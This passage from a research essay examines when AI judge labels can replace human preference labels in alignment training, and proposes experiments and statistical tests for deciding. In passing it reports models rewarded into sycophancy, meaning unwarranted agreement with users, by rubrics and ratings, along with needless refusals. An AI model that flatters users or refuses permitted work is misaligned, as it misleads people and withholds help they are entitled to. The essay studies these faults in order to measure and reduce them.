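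Lambert associates collapse mainly with models that train on their own repetitive, unfiltered output, and considers it largely avoidable by using several different generators, removing duplicates, filtering strongly and including some human data. Human writing protects the model here by bringing back things that the models have stopped producing. Human preference labels can't do that if the candidate answers are already all alike.

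### Where a rule and a judge may do better

A written rule applied by a judge model is most likely to beat human raters where the raters err in a known direction, the designers can say what they want instead, and the judge can recognise it. Needless refusals are the clearest case, since Mu and colleagues' rules balanced safety and usefulness better than human labels did. Correcting a user's factual mistake is also a good candidate, if the judge can look the fact up. Sharma and colleagues got the Claude 2 reward model to favour less sycophantic answers by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring.

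Admitting uncertainty probably belongs on the list too, since crowdworkers distrust cautious answers. Watching for rare violations probably does as well, because a judge that reads each conversation separately isn't influenced by the harmless ones before it, though its threshold may still be wrong. Nobody has yet compared a judge with well-instructed raters on either task.

Rules can also introduce the fault they were meant to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, which they picked because judges seemed likely to confuse them with agreement. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric, and on a matching rubric that favoured the opposite value.

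Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second, and it was higher with the first for all 20 values. The difference was small, and for 20 randomly chosen values it went in both directions. But nobody had asked for sycophancy, and someone who read the rubric for social harmony would have quickly spotted the problem.

Judges may apply a good rule badly and all make the same mistake, as Kohli's nine judges did on 5.1% of items, so reading the rules is not enough. If people check only the items where judges disagree, they will never see the ones where the judges are unanimously wrong. The two judges that shared so many errors about literature reviews would rarely have prompted a check.

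Judges can agree on a wrong label, so people need to check a random sample that includes unanimous verdicts. If judges share an error on 5.1% of items, a random sample of 100 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those errors. If they share an error on only one item in 1,000, people would need to check about 3,000 items for a 95% chance, so developers should also seek out rare but serious cases.

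The checkers need enough time and the relevant sources, and they should decide before they see the judge's verdict. Otherwise they may share its mistakes. Checks can also catch accidental errors, such as the scoring bug Wu describes in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI feedback. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found it only when they inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

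| Error | Source | Do more labels of the same kind help? | What does help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Mostly people | Yes | Pooling labels |
| Trust in confident wording | People | No | Checking facts against sources, trained raters |
| Reward for unwarranted agreement | Users' ratings, some paid raters, some rubrics | No | Balancing the data by whether the user is right, testing for sycophancy before release |
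| Reward for persuasion | Any labeller who can't see the evidence | No | Showing the labeller the evidence |
| Missing rare cases | People | Only if most people catch them | More positive cases in the feedback, correction against known answers |
| Preference for familiar text | Judge models | No | Different model families, a human-labelled sample |
| Hidden traits | Text from a model with the same base as the student | No, they make it worse | A different base model, testing the generator first |
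| Loss of variety | Repeated training on model output | No | Keeping the original human text, using several generators |

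## Which experiments would separate complementary from replaceable human data?

Counting how often human and synthetic labels agree is the easiest way to compare them, but the result can mislead. The two sets can train much the same behaviour even if they often differ, and a model trained on synthetic labels that nearly always match the human ones can still have a dangerous gap in its behaviour.

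Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Over ten rounds, a crowd watched pairs of clips and chose the better attempt at each task, with 50 people voting on every pair. The synthetic labels came from a formula that measures how well the figure is doing. The same formula scored the finished behaviour, so by the study's own standard the synthetic labels were never wrong. In the first round both sources labelled the same clips, with these results (a score of 1 matches a figure trained directly on the formula):

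| Task | Matching labels | Score after human labels | Score after synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The human labels and the formula agreed least on running, which also had the smallest difference in results. The labels disagreed with the formula on at least a quarter of pairs, yet training on them produced better behaviour as measured by that formula. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this is because the crowd could mark a tie, while the formula always ranked one clip higher, even when both showed aimless movement.

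After the last round of labels, the standing task scored 0.96 with synthetic labels and 0.61 with human labels, even though the two sources had agreed slightly more in the late rounds than in earlier ones. People apparently struggled to compare clips that were all nearly right. In the walking task, the figure trained on their labels ran instead of walking.

Results also varied by task in the Atari experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). On most games, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of labels computed from the game's true reward. But on Qbert, the player trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

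The converse risk is a judge that agrees with people almost all the time but fails on the cases that matter. If 1% of conversations contain a hint that the user is suicidal, a judge that misses every such hint can still agree with people 99% of the time. Something similar happened in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, where experts gave news summaries the top mark for consistency with the article 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small open model, was the only judge that gave top marks about as often, and it did far better than GPT-4o and Gemini on this criterion. But a judge that gave every summary the top mark would match the experts 89% of the time while missing every summary that misreports its article.

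A small share of wrong labels can harm training. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which errors in 10% of labels significantly worsened reinforcement learning, and *B-Pref* (2021) found that existing methods often performed poorly when simulated teachers made mistakes. Whether 90% agreement is good enough therefore depends on which labels disagree.

### Two tests of a judge's labels

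The alternative annotator test asks whether a judge represents a group of people as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three labellers and usually 50 to 150 items:

1. Set one labeller aside, say Ana.
2. On each item, count how many of the others agree with Ana and how many agree with the judge.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
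4. Test whether the judge's share is reliably greater than Ana's share minus ε, an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every labeller, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

If the judge's share is 80% and Ana's is 85%, then with ε at 0.1 the judge only has to beat 75%, so it wins against Ana if there are enough items to rule out chance. Passing the test is good evidence that the judge can stand in for a typical member of the group, within the margin set by ε.

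The recommended ε is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. These values suit someone who wants to save money, but they make the test most lenient where human judgement may be hardest to replace. The judges passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. A researcher who wants to know whether people are still needed should set ε to zero.

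A pass can also mean little when people hardly agree with one another. Omar and colleagues found that human agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between model outputs. In their simulations of the newer version of the test, a judge answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which excludes much of the data used in alignment training.

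The researcher also has to choose the judge before running the test. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers in economics and medicine, tested about 56 combinations of model and prompt on each of 103 grading criteria. At least one combination passed on 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all the combinations passed. With so many combinations per criterion, some of the best ones probably passed by luck. A test can also have too few labels per rater. The 288 raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* judged ten pairs each, which was too few to compare the judge reliably with any one of them.

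Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, offer a guarantee about a whole dataset instead. The user chooses a maximum error rate ε and a risk α. With a probability of at least 1 − α, no more than a share ε of the final labels will differ from what an expert would have given. (This ε is unrelated to the allowance in the annotator test.)

The judge labels every item and reports its confidence in each label. Experts label a random sample, which shows how errors build up as the user accepts less confident labels. The method finds the point where total errors might exceed the user's limit, and experts label everything beyond it. With 10,000 items and a 5% limit, the user can tolerate 500 errors. If the judge's 3,000 most confident labels contain at most 500 errors, but accepting more might exceed that limit, experts label the other 7,000.

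Candès and colleagues set both ε and α to 5% and tried this with GPT-4o on media bias, attitudes to global warming and misinformation. GPT-4o alone was wrong on 19% to 38% of items, so experts had to label 72% to 86% of them. On media bias, sending each article to either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the experts' share from 86% to 58%.

The guarantee covers only the average, so all 500 errors could concern the same subject, and they will mostly be cases where the judge was confident. A judge could miss every hint of suicide in the earlier example and still be well within a 5% limit. *Trust or Escalate* gives a similar guarantee for choices between two responses, and accepts the judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough to reach a chosen rate of agreement with people. Developers can use these methods to decide when to accept a judge's labels, but not to measure G, the gain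 from adding human labels to plentiful synthetic data.

### Crossing the amounts of human and synthetic labels

The most direct way to measure G is a grid that combines several amounts of human labels with several amounts of synthetic ones, separately for each behaviour:

1. One model writes pairs of responses to a common pool of prompts, so that both sources label the same kind of text.
2. People label a random sample of the pairs, and the judge labels all of them.
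3. The researchers train the same starting model on every combination of, say, 0, 500 or 5,000 human labels with 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 synthetic ones. They repeat each training run several times, because chance alone can make one run better than another.
4. At each amount of synthetic data, they compare the models trained with and without human labels.

The comparison with 500,000 synthetic labels matters most, because with only 5,000 the model may be short of data. The models without human labels should still train on the pairs that people labelled, using the judge's labels instead. Otherwise, any gain from adding human labels might come from the extra text.

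The researchers should also try more than one way of combining the labels, including the correction that Xia and colleagues propose. They should choose the best method on separate data and use its gain as G.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that some human labels will stay useful. It considers a researcher with a fixed budget and two AI guesses about every item, who can pay for the true answer or pay less for a judgement of which guess is closer. If the share of true answers becomes negligible, the researcher's estimate no longer converges on the truth, however much data there is. Whether the comparisons are worth buying depends on how much information they give for their cost. But the theory is about estimating a statistic, such as how hedging relates to politeness, and it assumes the expensive answer is correct. It can't show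 whether the remaining error is large enough to matter in a trained model.

### Predicting an expert from other people

Another test, from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), requires no training. It checks whether doctors use information that an algorithm lacks. Comparing their accuracy can't show this, because a doctor may make more mistakes than a risk score and still notice something in conversation that the score leaves out.

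Alur and colleagues tested whether doctors in an emergency department used information missing from a standard risk score when making decisions about patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. The researchers paired patients for whom the score had nearly identical inputs, randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs, and checked how well the swapped decisions fitted what the patients turned out to need. If the doctors had known nothing extra, the swapped decisions would have fitted about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, which is strong evidence that the doctors were using information the score lacked. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, to see whether their actions predict students' results in ways that administrative records can't explain.

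To use this test on preference labels, researchers need several experts to label each pair of responses. They predict one expert's choice from the judge's verdict, then check whether adding the other experts' choices improves the prediction. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 70% chance on a set of pairs, and the first expert picks A in 70% of them. If the first expert picks A 70% of the time whatever a second expert chose, the second expert's choice adds nothing to the judge's verdict. If the first expert picks A 85% of the time when the second chose A and 35% when the second chose B, the second expert has noticed something the verdict leaves out.

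A positive result supports a narrower conclusion here than in medicine, because the doctors had met the patients, whereas the judge and the people here have read the same text. It shows that this judge's verdict is incomplete, but another model might do better. The second person might also share a bias with the expert, such as a liking for long answers, and the test would count that as information. To reduce this risk, the held-out experts should have more time and better sources than the other labellers. Even then, a better prediction may not produce a better model, so the test is most useful for deciding which behaviours to test with the expensive grid.

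### Helping the same judge

If people do add something, researchers can find out why by giving the same judge different kinds of help and seeing which of them closes the gap:

| Help given to the judge | What it suggests if the gap closes | Check for another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting its scores to the human scale | It knew the answer but used the scale badly | Test on new items |
| General written criteria | It could apply the standard once told | Try equally long but irrelevant criteria |
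| Criteria written for each request | It lacked either knowledge or the right standard | Have people who haven't seen the responses write them |
| Human-labelled examples | It needed to see the standard applied | Attach the same labels to the wrong examples |
| A probe of its internal activations | It held information that its verdict left out | Train the same probe on simple features of the text |
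| Background documents | It lacked facts | Try documents about something else |

The checks matter because labelled examples can help for the wrong reason. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, no model passed on the news summaries without examples, but three passed after seeing four labelled ones, probably because the examples showed them how often experts give high marks. If examples with shuffled labels had worked as well, the models would have learned only how often to give high marks and nothing about summaries.

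A probe trained on thousands of human labels may learn the preference from them instead of finding it in the judge. But if a few hundred labels are enough, and the probe does much better than one trained on simple features, the judge probably already had most of the knowledge. Researchers can then train a model on the probe's labels, as in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, and measure whether new human labels still help.

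If no kind of help works, the judge may lack the knowledge, or people may have no settled preference to predict. Asking the same people to label the same pairs again a few weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations, because changed labels would suggest that their preferences aren't settled.

### Repeating the tests on newer judges

All these results come from one judge, and a newer one may not have the same weakness. Researchers should repeat the experiments with judges from several generations, keeping the prompts, human labels and starting model the same. If the gain from human labels shrinks with each generation, the need for them is probably temporary, but a lasting need becomes more likely if the gain stays the same while the judges improve at everything else.

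The two versions of the annotator test come close to such a comparison, because both used the same collection of news summaries. In January 2025, none of six models passed on these summaries without examples. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues found that replacing one expert with Gemini-3.1 Pro raised agreement from the experts' own 0.60 to 0.65, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54. The tests and prompts also changed between the two studies, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

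Candès and colleagues propose a method that could supply a simple measure of progress, the share of items that experts must still label to keep errors below 5%. That share could stay high even for an accurate model if the model's confidence doesn't reliably predict its errors.

Newer models' training data may include published human labels, which would make the models look better at judging than they are. Researchers should therefore keep part of the human data private. They should also collect some new labels each time they run the experiment, in case people's preferences have changed.

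### Controls

Several of the comparisons so far had faults that a better design could have avoided:

- People who supplied none of the labels should judge the finished models, without knowing which is which. If a judge model or the original labellers do it, they may reward their own habits.
- Both sources need equal care. Someone who rewrites the judge's prompt five times should revise the instructions to human labellers just as often. Otherwise the experiment may compare a polished method with a first draft, as happened with the human safety labels that rewarded evasive answers.
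- The researchers should count all the human input on the synthetic side, including principles, worked examples, hand-written prompts and labels used to choose the judge.
- They should publish their predictions in advance, along with the judge, the prompt and the smallest gain they would care about.

Human preferences helped train most judge models, so experiments that use these models include some human input even when they add no new human labels. A finding that new human labels add nothing may therefore mean that the labels used to train the judge were enough.

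AI can influence human labels too, since annotators may use a chatbot or see a model's suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows how to measure the effect of suggestions. Five crowdworkers labelled each quotation without help, and others labelled the same quotations after seeing suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, in three formats. An experiment on alignment data could include a similar unassisted group to show whether people add something of their own or mostly approve the model's suggestions.

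### How many comparisons?

Suppose people compare answers from two models, one trained with human labels and one without. If the labels make no difference, each model should win 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real win rate of 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the researchers need

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

comparisons, not counting ties. The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A win rate of 60% would need only about 190 comparisons, but 52% would need about 4,900.

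The comparisons have to be independent. If three people judge each prompt and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3, to about 1,250 on 416 prompts. The comparisons should also cover several trained copies of each model. With only one copy of each, a measured difference could be due to chance variation between training runs, however many comparisons are made.

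To show that human labels are replaceable, researchers must rule out any difference large enough to matter. Failing to detect a gain isn't enough. If the models are equal, researchers need about 860 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that the win rate lies between 45% and 55%.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, a full human evaluation with 500 pairs for each of 40 comparisons would have taken 20,000 judgements, so the study ran a much smaller one. A judge model can do most of the scoring if people measure its errors on a sample. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of a model's real wins but also labels 30% of its real losses as wins. If the measured win rate is 60%, the true rate p satisfies 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6, so p is 50% and the model has no real lead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a correction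 of this kind, with a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's scores and the human sample.

### What existing studies cover

The closest existing experiments each meet some of these conditions:

| Study | Same responses for both kinds of label? | Amounts of both varied together? | Who or what scored the result? | More than one generation of judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
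| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No, one mixture | People | No |
| Metcalf and colleagues | In the first round | No | The formula that made the synthetic labels | No, and no judge model |
| Ashok and May | No | Partly | Human-written tests | Partly, three models wrote examples |
| Liu and colleagues | Same pool, different subsets | No | Benchmarks with known winners | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues | No | Only at $13,000, with at least 95% spent on human data | A judge model, with a small check by two of the authors | No |

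None of these studies varies both amounts together and has people judge the trained models. Benchmarks are a poor substitute for human judgements. Liu and colleagues found that as reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, the most widely used reward-model benchmark, their scores on other benchmarks sometimes rose, but sometimes fell or stayed the same.

### One experiment on three behaviours

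A full experiment could cover three behaviours that seem likely to differ in how much they need human labels: refusing requests under a written policy, writing short stories, and answering questions on which people's values conflict. For the third, a grieving user who hasn't mentioned religion might ask for comfort, and the model would have to decide whether to offer religious comfort.

Trained annotators would label the refusals, published writers would label the stories, and equal numbers of religious and non-religious people would label the replies to the grieving user. Each behaviour would have 5,000 human labels and up to 500,000 synthetic ones from each of three generations of judge. The researchers would start with the prediction test, which needs few resources, then train the models in the grid. They would try the different kinds of help wherever human labels still improved the results.

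The preregistered comparison would be between models trained on all the synthetic labels and models trained on those labels plus the 5,000 human ones. People who had done none of the labelling would judge the models, with religious and non-religious people counted separately on the question about grief. Counting each judge generation separately, that makes 12 comparisons. Running 12 tests raises the chance of a false positive, so each comparison would need about 1,370 judgements instead of 780, or roughly 16,400 in total. Corrected scores from a judge model would be enough for the rest of the grid.

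| Behaviour | If human labels are already replaceable | If today's judges are the problem | If people make a lasting contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under a written policy | Win rates stay between 45% and 55% with every judge, with no more unsafe answers | Human labels help with the older judges, but not with the newest one or after splitting the policy into yes-or-no statements | Annotators keep catching dangers that the policy doesn't name, whichever judge is used |
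| Short stories | Other writers' choices add nothing to the judge's prediction of a held-out writer | A probe, or criteria learned from published fiction, removes the gain from new labels | New labels still help after every kind of help and in all three generations |
| Comfort for a grieving user | The judge predicts both groups as well as their own members do | Its errors about each group shrink with newer judges or a few examples from that group | One group's replies improve only when more of its members give labels |

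For refusals, the researchers should count unsafe answers separately, because a model could win most comparisons on tone and still give dangerous instructions once in a thousand requests. Detecting failures that rare would require a separate set of several thousand risky prompts.

Results can support the last column but cannot confirm it, because a gain that survives three generations of judge could still vanish with the fourth. The middle column is easier to confirm because it takes only one better judge or prompt that removes the gain.

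The stories would probably be the most expensive part. If each judgement cost about $16, as expert assessments of legal work do, the writers' 5,000 labels and 4,110 final comparisons would cost about $146,000. That is less than a third of what Lambert describes as a small commercial order for human data.
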